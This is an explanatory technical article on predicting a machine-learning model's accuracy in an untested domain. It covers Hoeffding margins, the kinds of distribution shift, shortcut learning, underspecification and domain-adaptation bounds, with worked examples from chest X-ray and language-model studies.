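# Predicting how a model will perform in a domain it has not been tested on

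## What an ordinary test score guarantees

Machine-learning models learn a task from examples, and developers usually test them on other examples kept out of training. The model's accuracy on those examples, called the held-out score, is a good guide to how it will perform on new examples of the same kind. But people often want to use a model in a different setting. A hospital might buy an X-ray classifier trained on another hospital's patients, or a law firm might use a language model for contract work when nobody has tested it on contracts. An a priori prediction is a forecast of how the model will perform in the new setting, made before there are any labelled results for it there. How far anyone can trust that forecast depends mostly on what they can reasonably assume about how the two settings differ.

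### The basic terms

For a classifier of chest X-rays (radiographs), the input is the image and the label is the correct answer, for instance whether the patient has pneumonia. The model is a fixed rule that turns each input into an answer. Most classifiers compute a number and answer "yes" when it passes a threshold, and the threshold is part of the model. A feature is any property of an input that a model could use, whether or not it does, such as a cloudy patch in the lung or the marker that a technician places at the edge of the image. The error rate is the share of inputs on which the model's answer differs from the label, and accuracy is the share on which they match.

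A domain is a distribution of inputs and their correct answers. It determines which cases turn up, how often, and what the right answer to each is. The source domain supplies the training data and the ordinary test data. The target domain is where someone intends to use the model. An input is out-of-distribution if it comes from a different distribution than the training data, which could be data from the same hospital a year later or from a different organ.

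For a language model, the input is a request, which includes everything the model receives before it responds, such as the user's question, standing instructions, earlier turns of the conversation, attached documents and tool output. There is rarely one correct response, so the label is replaced by a standard that a grader uses to accept or reject the response, and the error rate is the share of requests that end in a rejection. The source domain is harder to define than for other models, because the training text is an enormous mixture and the ordinary test is often a benchmark whose questions come from a different source. The score from such a benchmark strictly applies only to the distribution its questions were drawn from. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) lists new laws, prompt styles, tools and users among the changes that a language model faces in use.

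### One fixed model and a fresh sample

Suppose the model is finished, and somebody then draws n labelled examples at random from the source domain. On each example the model is either right or wrong. The measured accuracy is therefore an average of n independent yes-or-no outcomes, and the expected value of that average is the model's true accuracy in the source domain. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such an average can stray from its expected value:

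P( |measured accuracy − true accuracy| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²)

Call the right-hand side δ, the risk of a misleading sample that one is prepared to run. Solving for ε gives the margin in the form that *PAC Bayesian Performance Guarantees for Deep (Stochastic) Networks in Medical Imaging* (2021) uses for a model fixed in advance:

ε = √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

With 10,000 held-out examples and 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(2/δ) is about 3.69. Dividing by 20,000 gives 0.000184, and the square root of that is 0.0136. For at least 95% of test samples, then, the measured accuracy is within about 1.4 percentage points of the true source accuracy. If the classifier got 92% of the test examples right, its true source accuracy is between roughly 90.6% and 93.4%, unless the sample was one of the exceptions.

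Sample size, precision and confidence trade off against one another, as the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) explains. Raising the confidence to 99% with the same 10,000 examples widens the margin to 1.6 points. With only 1,000 examples, the 95% margin is 4.3 points, and halving any margin takes four times as many examples. The formula does not depend on the model's size, how its developers trained it or which features it relies on. This makes the guarantee very general, but it also means that a held-out score gives no information about how the model would handle other kinds of input.

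In practice, test examples may not be independent. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) describes a widely used dataset for finding tumours in lymph-node tissue, in which the ordinary test set has 33,560 small image patches. The formula gives a margin of 0.7 points for a test set of that size. But the patches come from the same 30 slides as the training patches, so the margin applies to further patches from those slides, not to new patients, even at the same three hospitals.

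The guarantee also requires that nobody chose the model by looking at the test examples. Imagine a team that scores 1,000 candidate models on the same 10,000 examples and keeps the winner. Each score taken alone has at most a 5% chance of being off by more than 1.4 points, but among 1,000 scores some may well be, and picking the highest favours the models that the sample happened to flatter. The cure is a uniform bound, one that holds for all the candidates at once. Zhao derives the simplest version by adding up the failure probabilities of the candidates, which puts their number, |H|, into the margin:

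ε = √( ( ln(2|H|) + ln(1/δ) ) / (2n) )

The margin grows only from 1.4 to 2.3 points for 1,000 candidates, and to 3.0 for a million. Training also uses data to choose a model, but it chooses from an infinite set, so an accuracy measured on the training examples needs a far wider bound. For infinite sets, the classical theory counts the different ways the models could label a finite sample. *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (Gorriz, 2026) uses a bound of this kind for the case where the same sample is used to fit and evaluate a model. Zhao notes that for modern deep networks, bounds based on counting parameters are often vacuous, meaning that they permit any error rate. A fresh test set avoids this problem as long as it stays fresh. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) points out that when developers return to the same test set over many rounds of development,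 information about it leaks into the model and the reported performance drifts away from the true performance.

### The step that fails in a new domain

Hoeffding's inequality bounds how far an average is likely to be from its expected value. For a test score, that expected value is the model's accuracy in the domain that supplied the test examples. If the examples come from hospital A and the model is used at hospital B, the bound is still valid, but only for accuracy at A. Another million examples from A would tighten the bound but still guarantee nothing about accuracy at B.

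Zhao writes the error rate in the target domain as the error rate in the source domain plus a remainder, Δ, the change in error from switching distributions. A held-out score measures the first term but doesn't constrain Δ. Δ can be large, but it can also be zero, or negative if the new domain is easier. So the lack of a guarantee doesn't mean that a model will fail, and the record of models moved from one hospital to another supports this.

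Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on radiographs from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, separately and together, and tested them on images from each other's hospitals and from Indiana. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The network trained on NIH images reached 0.750 on held-out NIH images, 0.695 at Mount Sinai and 0.725 in Indiana. In three of five comparisons, networks did significantly worse on images from outside hospitals. The two exceptions both involve Indiana, which had only 39 cases of pneumonia. The uncertainty interval for the NIH network there runs from 0.644 to 0.807, which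 does not rule out a drop as large as the one at Mount Sinai.

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) report more mixed results in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*. They trained two networks on NIH images and tested them at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. The first network's average AUC fell only from 0.857 to 0.824 over the findings that NIH and Stanford share, and rose from 0.829 to 0.893 over those that NIH and Hanoi share. Its yes-or-no answers held up much less well. With thresholds tuned at NIH, it detected 42.4% of the cases of edema (fluid in the lungs) at NIH but only one of 121 (0.8%) at Stanford. It still ranked the Stanford edema cases well, with an AUC above 0.82, but nearly all of them scored below the threshold. For some other findings, the share of detected cases went up. A forecast that was nearly right about the network's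 ranking at Stanford could therefore have been very wrong about the answers a doctor would see.

### The kinds of shift

We can't say anything about Δ without specifying what changes between the domains and what stays the same. Let X be the input and Y the label.

Under covariate shift, how often each input appears, P(X), changes, while the correct answer to each input, P(Y|X), stays the same. For example, Hospital B may see older patients. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) names different scanners and imaging protocols as a common cause. For tissue slides, *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets for studying such shifts, gives differences in staining as the main source of variation between hospitals. A new scanner can also make the same anatomy look different, which Castro and colleagues call acquisition shift to distinguish it from a change in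 the patients. The assumption that the correct answer to each image stays the same on a new scanner needs an argument, since a blurrier image may no longer settle the diagnosis.

Under label shift, the frequency of each answer, P(Y), changes, but the distribution of inputs for each answer, P(X|Y), stays the same. In Zech and colleagues' data, pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai radiographs and 1.2% of those from NIH. Suppose that pneumonia looks alike in both places, and that a certain shadow appears in 80% of patients who have it and 10% of those who do not. A patient with the shadow then has pneumonia with a probability of about 81% at Mount Sinai and about 9% at NIH, so a model that has learned the Mount Sinai odds will raise many false alarms at NIH.

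If only the prevalence of a disease changes (pure label shift), sick patients look the same as before, and a fixed threshold catches the same share of them. Prevalence alone therefore cannot explain the collapse at Stanford, although edema was far more common in the Stanford test set (about 17% of radiographs, against 2% at NIH). The images, the severity of the cases, or what counted as edema must also have changed.

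The last possibility is concept shift, in which the relation between input and correct answer changes, so that the same image would get a different label. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) traces it to changes in diagnostic criteria, clinical guidelines or the definition of an outcome. It can also arise when different people label the images, such as trainees at one hospital and senior radiologists at the other. In the study by Chapagai and colleagues, software extracted the NIH labels from written reports, while panels of radiologists agreed on the Stanford and Hanoi labels. The study suggests that cleaner labels are one reason the model scored better in Hanoi and, if so, part of the improvement came from how its answers were marked rather than from the answers themselves.

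Finally, the mix of subgroups may change while the task stays the same within each group. Radiographers take some chest images from behind, usually with the patient standing, and others from the front, often at the bedside. Images from the front made up 38.4% of the NIH test set but 83.7% of the 202 Stanford images with a recorded view. If a classifier were 95% accurate on images from behind and 80% accurate on images from the front at both hospitals, its overall accuracy would be 89.2% with the NIH mix and 82.4% with the Stanford mix.

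In practice, moves to a new domain tend to combine several of these changes. Hernandez, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Where slide-level foundation-model classifiers fail on atypical breast lesions*, tested breast-tissue classifiers on slides from a second hospital, where a pathologist had picked slides with a single type of lesion each. The share of benign slides that the classifiers correctly cleared fell from about half to between 0% and 7%, which they attribute to differences in how the hospitals produced the images. But distinguishing atypical cells from an early carcinoma, which is notoriously hard, became easier, with AUCs of 0.92 to 0.96. This is probably because each new slide had only one type of lesion, while in the original collection the two often appeared side by side on one slide.

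Naming the type of shift matters because each type has a different remedy. For this reason, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) developed a method for telling a change in prevalence from a change in the images, in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*. But a name is only a hypothesis, and Zhao considers the most common mistake to be naming a shift without checking that the part assumed to be stable is stable. Even when the name is correct, we may not know which features the model uses. If it uses a shortcut feature, which goes with the right answer in the source domain but may not elsewhere, an otherwise sound forecast can be wrong.

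### What a forecaster may know beforehand

People who have to make the forecast differ greatly in what they have to go on. From least to most, they may hold:

1. A description of the target domain. For a hospital this would cover the patients, the scanners and protocols, and who assigns the labels and by what rules. Castro and colleagues recommend collecting exactly this kind of background before anything else, because the images alone often cannot reveal it.
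2. Scores of other models, or of the same model on other domains. These help to the extent that the new case resembles the old ones. Anyone who had extrapolated from Stanford to Hanoi would have expected a slight fall in AUC and been wrong about the direction.
3. Unlabelled inputs from the target domain, such as a month of radiographs that nobody has yet read. *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026) holds that performance at another hospital is unknowable in advance without labels from there, but finds that unlabelled images can still help in choosing a model. Its ranking of six chest X-ray models agreed with their true order with a rank correlation of up to 0.943, which for six models means that two neighbours had swapped places. A good ranking still leaves the accuracy of the top model unknown.
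4. Labelled inputs from the target domain. Hoeffding's inequality now applies again, with the target domain in the place of the source. A hundred randomly drawn cases give a margin of nearly 14 points, which is crude, but it is a margin around the right number.

The first three kinds of information count as a priori, while using the fourth amounts to testing the model. It is natural to discuss the methods in this order, but the theory comes first because it shows what each kind of information could establish, even with an unlimited amount of it.

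## Why weakly represented features leave the result open

A model's held-out score puts no limit on how much its accuracy can change in a new domain. This is because training adjusts the model until its answers match the labels on the source examples, and usually many different rules would match them about equally well. Only some of those rules also work in the target domain.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a simple network trained to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner and the moons in the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned to classify them by location. At least two other rules would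 also have worked on the test images with the same layout: classifying by shape, or counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller.

The general argument has five steps:

1. Training compares the model's answers with the labels on source examples only. It therefore determines the model's behaviour only along the features that varied in those examples.
2. Success in the target domain may depend on a feature that hardly varied in the source, or on separating two features that went together there.
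3. If so, several models fit the source data about equally well but give different answers in the target domain.
4. These models all get about the same held-out score, because the held-out examples come from the source domain too.
5. The score therefore can't show which of these models the training produced, and accuracy in the target domain remains open.

The word "may" in step 2 is essential, because whether success depends on such a feature varies by target domain, and often it doesn't. Step 3 also requires a model flexible enough to express more than one of the competing rules, which is rarely in doubt for a modern network. The conclusion is about what a forecaster can know. A model that relies on location still gives definite answers on the new images, and those answers might be right. Formal impossibility results make the conclusion precise.

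### What "weakly correlated with the training data" can mean

People often explain a model's failure in a new domain by saying that what mattered there was only weakly correlated with the training data. This explanation can mean three different things.

The decisive feature may have hardly varied in the training data. For example, a model might be trained on images from hospital A, which treats almost only adults, and then used at hospital B, which treats many children. Too few of A's images show what is distinctive about children's lungs for the model to learn how it relates to the diagnosis. The model will still give an answer for each child, but the training data do little to determine how it uses that feature.

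Alternatively, the feature may have varied a lot but carried little information about the answer. Suppose small calcified spots are common at hospital A, and equally common in patients with and without the disease. A well-trained model learns to ignore them, and A's data strongly support doing so. Ignoring them causes errors at hospital B only if the spots are associated with the disease there, either because the relation has changed or because the spots matter only in combination with something that A's patients lacked.

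A shortcut feature can carry a lot of information in training and then stop doing so in a new domain. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of image classifiers that recognise cows by the grass around them and fail when the cow is on a beach. They also cite a pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues, in which the network had learned to identify the hospital system almost perfectly, for instance from a metal token visible in the scan. Pneumonia was much more common at one hospital than at the other, so identifying the hospital helped greatly in predicting the diagnosis, but the token is useless for this at a third hospital.

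If the feature hardly varied in the training data, examples in which it varies would resolve the uncertainty. If it varied but carried no information, more data from the source would only confirm that it can be ignored there, but the forecaster needs to know whether that will still be true in the new domain. If the training data contain a shortcut, they favour a rule that will fail in the new domain, and the useful examples are those in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

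### Two features with the same score

Suppose half of all cases are positive and a model can use two yes-or-no features. In the source domain, each feature matches the label in 90% of cases. In the target domain, the first still does, but the second matches in only 30%.

A model that follows the first feature and a model that follows the second both score 90% on held-out data, but in the target domain the first model scores 90% and the second scores 30%. A larger held-out set won't separate them, because their true accuracy in the source domain is identical.

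Combining the two features does not improve the held-out score if their errors are independent. The features then agree in 82% of source cases, and in the other 18% each is right half the time, so no rule based on these two features can beat 90%. A model that follows both when they agree and picks one at random when they disagree also scores 90%, but it would score 60% in the target domain. The same held-out score is therefore compatible with target accuracies of 90%, 60% and 30%.

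If the shortcut were slightly more reliable in the source domain, matching the label in 95% of cases, following it would be the best rule there. A developer who chose the model with the highest held-out score would then choose the one that scores 30% in the target domain.

Someone who suspects what the two features are can look at source cases where they disagree and see which one the model follows. This takes no data from the target domain, but it only works if someone has thought of the shortcut and the source contains such cases. The stars and moons data had none, because location and shape always agreed. Methods that forecast accuracy from unlabelled inputs can also fail when a model relies on this kind of shortcut.

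### A feature that barely varied

Linear regression shows how the uncertainty grows as a feature varies less. The model multiplies each feature by a coefficient and adds the results to predict a number. Least squares picks the coefficients that minimise the squared error on the n training examples. Assume that the true relation is linear and the same in both domains, that the features average zero, and that each label includes random noise with variance σ². The excess error is the average squared error minus σ², the error that noise makes unavoidable.

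Lei, Hu and Lee (2021), in *Near-Optimal Linear Regression under Distribution Shift*, start from the fact that the estimated coefficients scatter around the true ones with covariance (σ²/n)·Σ_S⁻¹, where Σ_S holds the variances and covariances of the source features. An error in a coefficient matters in proportion to how much its feature varies where the model is used. With Σ_T for the target features, this gives:

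expected excess error on the target ≈ (σ²/n) · trace(Σ_S⁻¹ Σ_T)

If the features are uncorrelated, the trace is the sum, over all features, of the ratio of target variance to source variance.

In one example, n = 1000, σ² = 1 and there are two features. Their variances are 1 and 0.01 in the source, and both are 1 in the target.

- On the source, the excess error is (1/1 + 0.01/0.01)/1000 = 0.002.
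- On the target, it is (1/1 + 1/0.01)/1000 = 0.101.

The excess error is about fifty times larger on the target than on the source, although nothing about the correct answers has changed. The standard error is about 0.03 for the first coefficient and about 0.32 for the second. The uncertainty in the second coefficient adds little error on source data because the feature it multiplies is nearly always close to zero there. Including the noise, the total squared error rises only from 1.002 to 1.101, so the model would still be usable in this case. But if the second feature had a source variance of 0.0001, the excess error would be about 10 on the target and still 0.002 on the source.

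If the source variance is zero, every value of the second coefficient fits the source data equally well, so more source data doesn't help. With a variance of 0.01, more data does help, but reducing the excess error on the target to 0.002 would take 50,500 examples instead of 1,000.

A better training method can't overcome this limit in general. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang and colleagues, 2023) derives the same kind of formula for a broad class of models, with the Fisher information (a measure of how much the data reveal about the model's parameters) in place of the variances. It also proves that, in the worst case, no algorithm without target labels can beat ordinary maximum likelihood by more than a constant factor. The limit therefore comes from the data rather than the method, under the proof's favourable assumptions of covariate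 shift and a model family that contains the true relation.

### Identical training runs with different results

Engineers rarely know the decisive features of a real task, so they can't do this calculation, but they can train the same model many times and see whether the results agree. D'Amour and colleagues did this for several kinds of model in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models with equally strong held-out performance in the source domain. They distinguish this from a structural failure, in which the best model for the source is a bad model for the target, as with the shortcut that is right 95% of the time. When a procedure is underspecified, models that are good and bad for the target score equally well on the source, so something other than the score determines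 which one training returns.

Their simplest example is a standard epidemic model with two unknowns, the rate β at which an infected person infects others and the number of days D that person stays infectious. Early on, cases grow at a daily rate of β − 1/D, so a forecaster can estimate only that difference from early case counts. β = 0.2 with D = 10 and β = 0.6 with D = 2 both give a rate of 0.1, with cases doubling about every seven days. But at the peak, 15% of the population is infected in the first epidemic and 1.5% in the second. Even with perfect data from the first weeks, a forecaster could not tell which epidemic was under way without knowing how long people stay infectious.

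D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, changing only the random seed, which determines random choices such as the starting weights. They also trained 30 copies of BiT, a larger network that had first learned from a much bigger image collection. Within each group, the copies scored almost identically on ordinary test images but differed much more on some kinds of degraded images. Developers have no reason to prefer one seed to another, so the choice between copies that differed on degraded images was arbitrary.

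They found the same pattern in text. They pre-trained the language model BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times for each task, which gave 100 models per task. Models with similar scores on ordinary tests differed in how much they relied on shortcuts such as gender stereotypes. In genomics, they built 1,000 predictors by varying which genetic variants they chose from groups that tend to be inherited together. Such variants can replace one another as predictors in the population that supplied the training data, but not necessarily in a population with different ancestry. The 2022 journal version also reports evidence of underspecification in fields including medical imaging and clinical risk prediction from patient records.

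Comparing seeds can reveal the problem but can't rule it out, because all 50 copies might rely on the same shortcut. They would then agree with each other and still fail in the new domain.

### Ambiguous and narrow data in language models

ResNet-50 and BERT are small and old by current standards. Researchers have more recently experimented on post-training, the stage in which developers teach a language model how to respond to requests after it has learned to continue text. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) deliberately added two kinds of defect to post-training data. In the "feature ambiguity" datasets, the approved responses shared an irrelevant pattern, such as a date or a certain word. In the "distributional narrowness" datasets, the approved responses covered only a small part of the task, such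 as arithmetic problems whose answers were all between 1 and 5.

They planted each defect in either 10% or 90% of the examples and then tested the models on a broader range of requests. They used three Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, nine datasets and three training methods, for a total of 162 trained models across the two defect rates. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce the approved responses, while DPO and KTO learn from both approved and rejected ones. The table gives the average accuracy (%) across the three models, first with 10% of the data affected and then with 90%.

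| Task and planted defect | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, irrelevant word | 55.1 → 56.7 | 77.5 → 78.1 | 80.2 → 80.7 |
| Arithmetic, answers only from 1 to 5 | 53.8 → 64.3 | 78.7 → 77.9 | 80.0 → 75.1 |
| Questions on a passage, irrelevant word | 46.6 → 46.9 | 30.5 → 30.7 | 31.1 → 30.6 |
| Questions on a passage, irrelevant date | 39.9 → 42.3 | 31.1 → 30.2 | 30.4 → 31.7 |
| Questions on a passage, answer always late in the text | 43.9 → 32.0 | 30.5 → 30.1 | 30.2 → 29.0 |
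| Questions on a passage, approved response always "no answer" | 46.5 → 10.8 | 30.9 → 28.4 | 30.7 → 20.0 |
| Writing under constraints, three-word vocabulary | 38.5 → 32.9 | 40.1 → 37.1 | 38.4 → 39.9 |

Only four of these 21 comparisons show a drop of more than five points. The largest, from 46.5% to 10.8%, came when nearly all the approved responses were "no answer", so the examples rarely showed what to do when the passage contained an answer. Yet an equally artificial restriction on arithmetic answers coincided with a gain of more than ten points under supervised fine-tuning. The irrelevant words did almost no harm, perhaps because a model can include the word and still solve the problem. On two other writing tasks, most models scored at or near zero regardless of the share of affected data.

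The small differences are weak evidence, since Shuieh and colleagues trained one model per combination and compared lightly affected data with heavily affected data rather than with clean data. But the large differences are enough to show that the outcome depends on the task and the training method as well as on the defect in the data.

Such patterns can arise unintentionally, because developers assemble post-training data from many separate datasets, each meant to teach one behaviour and each with its own phrasing and formatting. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that models pick up these incidental patterns and may, for example, reject a true fact because the question came in a particular format. The paper introduced one tool to search for such behaviour and another to trace it to specific training data, and it reported cases in the open model Tülu 3 and in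 leading commercial models of late 2025, including Claude 4.5 and GPT-5.1. So neither scale nor broad pre-training had removed the problem by then, though a search designed to find failures doesn't show how common they are.

### Why models often generalise anyway

Models often work in new domains even though the training data leave so much open. The two X-ray networks in the previous section kept most of their ability to rank patients when they were moved to other hospitals. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) cites recent studies in which fine-tuned language models generalised strongly to out-of-distribution data, as well as earlier work in which fine-tuning distorted a model's features and made it generalise poorly.

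The data alone do not determine which rule a model learns. Every learner has an inductive bias, which makes some rules easier to learn than others. Geirhos and colleagues name four sources of this bias: the architecture, the training data, the loss function that training minimises, and the optimisation procedure. If the bias favours a rule that works in the target domain, the model will do well there, even though weak correlation with the training data meant that its held-out score could not guarantee this.

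The stars and moons example shows how much the architecture can matter. The network that classified images by location was fully connected, so it treated each position in the image as a separate input. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters everywhere in the image, could not have taken this shortcut. A convolutional network trained on the same images and given the same ordinary test would therefore have used a different rule.

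In the regression example with zero source variance, a common default is to choose the smallest coefficients that fit the data, which sets the undetermined one to zero. This adds 0.01 to the squared error on the target if the coefficient's true value is 0.1, and 9 if it is 3. The lower bound of Ge and colleagues doesn't contradict this, because it concerns the worst case, and preferring small coefficients can give an error below the bound when the true coefficient is small. Someone who can justify a limit on the size of the missing coefficient can also limit the added error, which is the idea behind omitted-variable bounds.

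A model's preferences can also lead it to generalise in a way that nobody intended. Standard image networks rely heavily on texture, and Geirhos and colleagues show a picture of a cat with the texture of an elephant's skin, which such networks classify as an elephant. The runs with different seeds show that preferences may also be too weak to determine how a model generalises.

*Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, by Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), gives some idea of how regular these preferences are in language models. For each of 24 traits, such as cooperation or risk-taking, they fine-tuned three models on 50 demonstrations of that trait and measured how other traits changed. The changes in one model predicted those in the others fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.71, even though the demonstrations contained nothing explicit about the other traits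 and the models could have changed in unrelated ways. Some of this agreement is unsurprising because two of the three models are the same network before and after its developer's post-training.

The side effects also depended on the training method. Reinforcement learning, with a score for the trait as the reward, produced side effects that had a rank correlation of only 0.42 with those of fine-tuning on demonstrations. Regular side effects can also be unwelcome. For example, fine-tuning on demonstrations of cooperation made all three models more willing to comply with harmful requests.

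## Bounds that hold when the shift is restricted

A learner's inductive biases often help it in a new domain, but they don't guarantee good performance. To prove a bound on the error there, we have to restrict how the target domain may differ from the source. Several restrictions are strong enough to give a bound, but the bound may be too high to be useful, or we may be unable to check beforehand whether the restriction holds.

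### A bound from the distance between the domains

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound for two-way classification that much later work builds on. It concerns a class of models, such as all linear classifiers, or all the networks that one architecture allows. Write ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) for the error rates of a model h in the source and target domains. Write ε_S(h, h′) and ε_T(h, h′) for how often two models h and h′ give different answers there. The bound is

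ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½·d + λ

λ is the lowest joint error of any single model in the class. Of all the models, take the one whose error rates in the two domains have the smallest sum, and call it h*. Then λ = ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*).

d measures the distance between the domains. For every pair of models in the class, compare how often the two disagree on source inputs with how often they disagree on target inputs. d is twice the largest difference found for any pair, so it lies between 0 and 2. The lecture slides by Feng and Tian (2024), *Generic Analysis of Domain Adaptation by Divergence Notions*, define d without the factor of two, and the ½ then disappears from the bound.

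The proof takes three steps:

1. Whenever h is wrong on a target input, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree. So ε_T(h) ≤ ε_T(h*) + ε_T(h, h*).
2. The two models form one of the pairs that d covers, so they can't disagree much more often in the target than in the source: ε_T(h, h*) ≤ ε_S(h, h*) + ½·d.
3. Whenever h and h* disagree on a source input, at least one of them is wrong. So ε_S(h, h*) ≤ ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*).

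Putting the steps together gives ε_S(h) + ½·d on the right-hand side, plus the two error rates of h*, which add up to λ.

We can compute this bound for the earlier example, where the first feature is 90% reliable in both domains and the second drops from 90% in the source to 30% in the target. Suppose the class contains just two models, one for each feature, and the features err independently. The models then disagree on 18% of source inputs and 66% of target inputs, so ½·d is 0.66 − 0.18 = 0.48. The model that follows the first feature is wrong 10% of the time in both domains, so λ is 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20. Both models have a source error of 0.10, so the bound on the target error of each is 0.10 + 0.48 + 0.20 = 0.78.

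The true target errors are 70% for the model that relies on the shortcut and 10% for the other. The bound holds for both models and is fairly close for one, but it doesn't help us tell which is which, because the models have the same source error and the bound's other two terms depend only on the class as a whole.

The distance d is restricted to disagreements between models in the class, so it ignores differences between domains that could not affect the models' answers. Ben-David and colleagues start from a bound that uses a broader distance, which compares how probable every possible set of inputs is in the two domains. They replace this bound because nobody can estimate the broader distance accurately from a finite sample, and because that distance is needlessly strict. If every image from hospital B had a faint watermark, the broader distance between the two hospitals would be as large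 as possible, even for a class of models too simple to detect the watermark.

### What a forecaster can estimate

Whether two models disagree on an input doesn't depend on the correct answer, so in principle a forecaster can estimate d from unlabelled inputs. Measuring λ requires target labels, because λ includes the error of h* in the target domain. Anyone with enough target labels to measure λ well could test the model directly instead.

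λ also has to account for any change in the correct answers. As an extreme case, suppose hospital B receives exactly the same images as hospital A but reverses every label. The inputs are identical, so d is zero. But any model that is right at A is wrong at B, so its two error rates always add up to 1, and λ is 1.

A forecaster therefore has to argue from knowledge of the task that λ is small. Ben-David and colleagues do this for the task of telling favourable Amazon product reviews from unfavourable ones. Reviewers of books and of kitchenware use different vocabularies, but a classifier that gives positive weight to all words of praise and negative weight to all words of complaint should work for both. This argument is reasonable for reviews, but it would be harder to make for two hospitals with different diagnostic criteria.

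Choosing a more flexible class of models doesn't avoid this problem. A large network could in effect detect which hospital an image came from and apply that hospital's rule, so λ might be tiny even if the rules for correct answers differed between hospitals. But the same class would probably also contain two networks that agree on nearly all source images and disagree on nearly all target images, which would bring d close to 2.

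Even d is hard to compute, because it requires a search over all pairs of models. In practice, people train a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs and use

proxy distance = 2 · (1 − 2 · error rate of the domain classifier)

If the domain classifier does no better than guessing, its error rate is 0.5 and the proxy is 0. If it is always right, the proxy is 2. Take a model with a 5% error rate in the source:

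- If the domain classifier is wrong 45% of the time, the proxy is 0.2, and the bound comes to 0.05 + 0.10 + λ = 0.15 + λ.
- If it is wrong 10% of the time, the proxy is 1.6, and the bound comes to 0.05 + 0.80 + λ = 0.85 + λ. This is useless for a two-way task, where guessing already gives an error rate of 0.5.

The proxy tends to be too low, because a better domain classifier might separate the domains more often and because the proxy is based only on single models, while d is based on pairs. A high proxy is therefore good evidence that the bound is useless, but a low one doesn't establish that the target error is below 0.15 + λ. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues used this proxy in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* (2006) and warned that it gives no valid upper bound on the target error.

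A fully valid version also needs an allowance for estimating d from a sample. This allowance grows with the VC dimension of the class, which is the largest number of inputs that its models can label in every possible way. The study of Amazon reviews used linear classifiers with a VC dimension of 1,601 and had at least 5,000 unlabelled reviews for each type of product. With 5,000 reviews, the allowance in the theorem is about 9.7, although no error rate can exceed 1. Reducing it to 0.1 would require nearly 100 million unlabelled reviews from each domain.

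The proxy is more useful as a rough guide. When the target was clothing reviews, classifiers trained on reviews of more distant product types made more errors, even though the distance alone was well above one half for books and DVDs. But an experiment in the 2006 paper shows that the distance can be misleading by itself. Ben-David and colleagues trained a program on financial news to label words by part of speech, then applied it to biomedical abstracts. They compared three ways of representing the text: the original three million yes-or-no features, a random compression of these, and a compression built around features common in both domains.

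| Representation | Proxy distance | Error rate on biomedical text |
|---|---|---|
| Original features | 1.796 | 25.3% |
| Random compression | 0.223 | 56.1% |
| Compression around shared features | 0.211 | 21.6% |

At a distance of 1.796, the domain classifier was right about 95% of the time, yet three quarters of the word labels were still correct, so a large distance doesn't imply failure. The random compression made the domains look alike mostly by discarding information the task required, so performance was poor on the source as well. A small distance implies success only if the source error and λ are also small.

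### Weighting the source examples

If only the mix of inputs changes (covariate shift), there is a more direct method, which concerns the model in use rather than a whole class. Each source input gets an importance weight, which is how many times more probable it is in the target domain than in the source:

w(x) = P_T(x) / P_S(x)

The weighted average of the model's errors on source examples then equals the target error in expectation. Inputs that are more common in the target than in the source count for more, and the source labels remain correct.

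Suppose a feature, such as a type of implant, appears in 1% of 10,000 held-out source examples and in 50% of target inputs. Cases with the implant are otherwise alike in both domains, and so are cases without it. The model is right on 95% of the 9,900 examples without the implant but on only 70% of the 100 with it, so its held-out score is 94.75%.

Each example with the implant gets a weight of 0.50/0.01 = 50, and each of the others gets 0.50/0.99, or about 0.505. The weighted estimate of the target accuracy is 82.5%, halfway between 95% and 70%. The estimated target error is therefore 17.5%, compared with a source error of 5.25%, and the estimate uses no target labels. For comparison, the best domain classifier that uses only the implant would be wrong 25.5% of the time, so the previous method's bound would be 0.54 + λ.

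The cost is precision, because 100 examples now determine half of the estimate. A standard measure of the loss is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted examples that would give about the same precision:

effective sample size = n / (mean of w²)

Here the mean squared weight is 0.01 × 50² + 0.99 × 0.505², or about 25.25, so the 10,000 weighted examples give about as much precision as 400 unweighted ones. Only 100 of the examples have the implant, so the measured accuracy on those cases has a margin of error of nearly 14 points. Those cases make up half of the target, so they add nearly 7 points of uncertainty to the estimate, whereas the original held-out score has a margin of error of 1.4 points.

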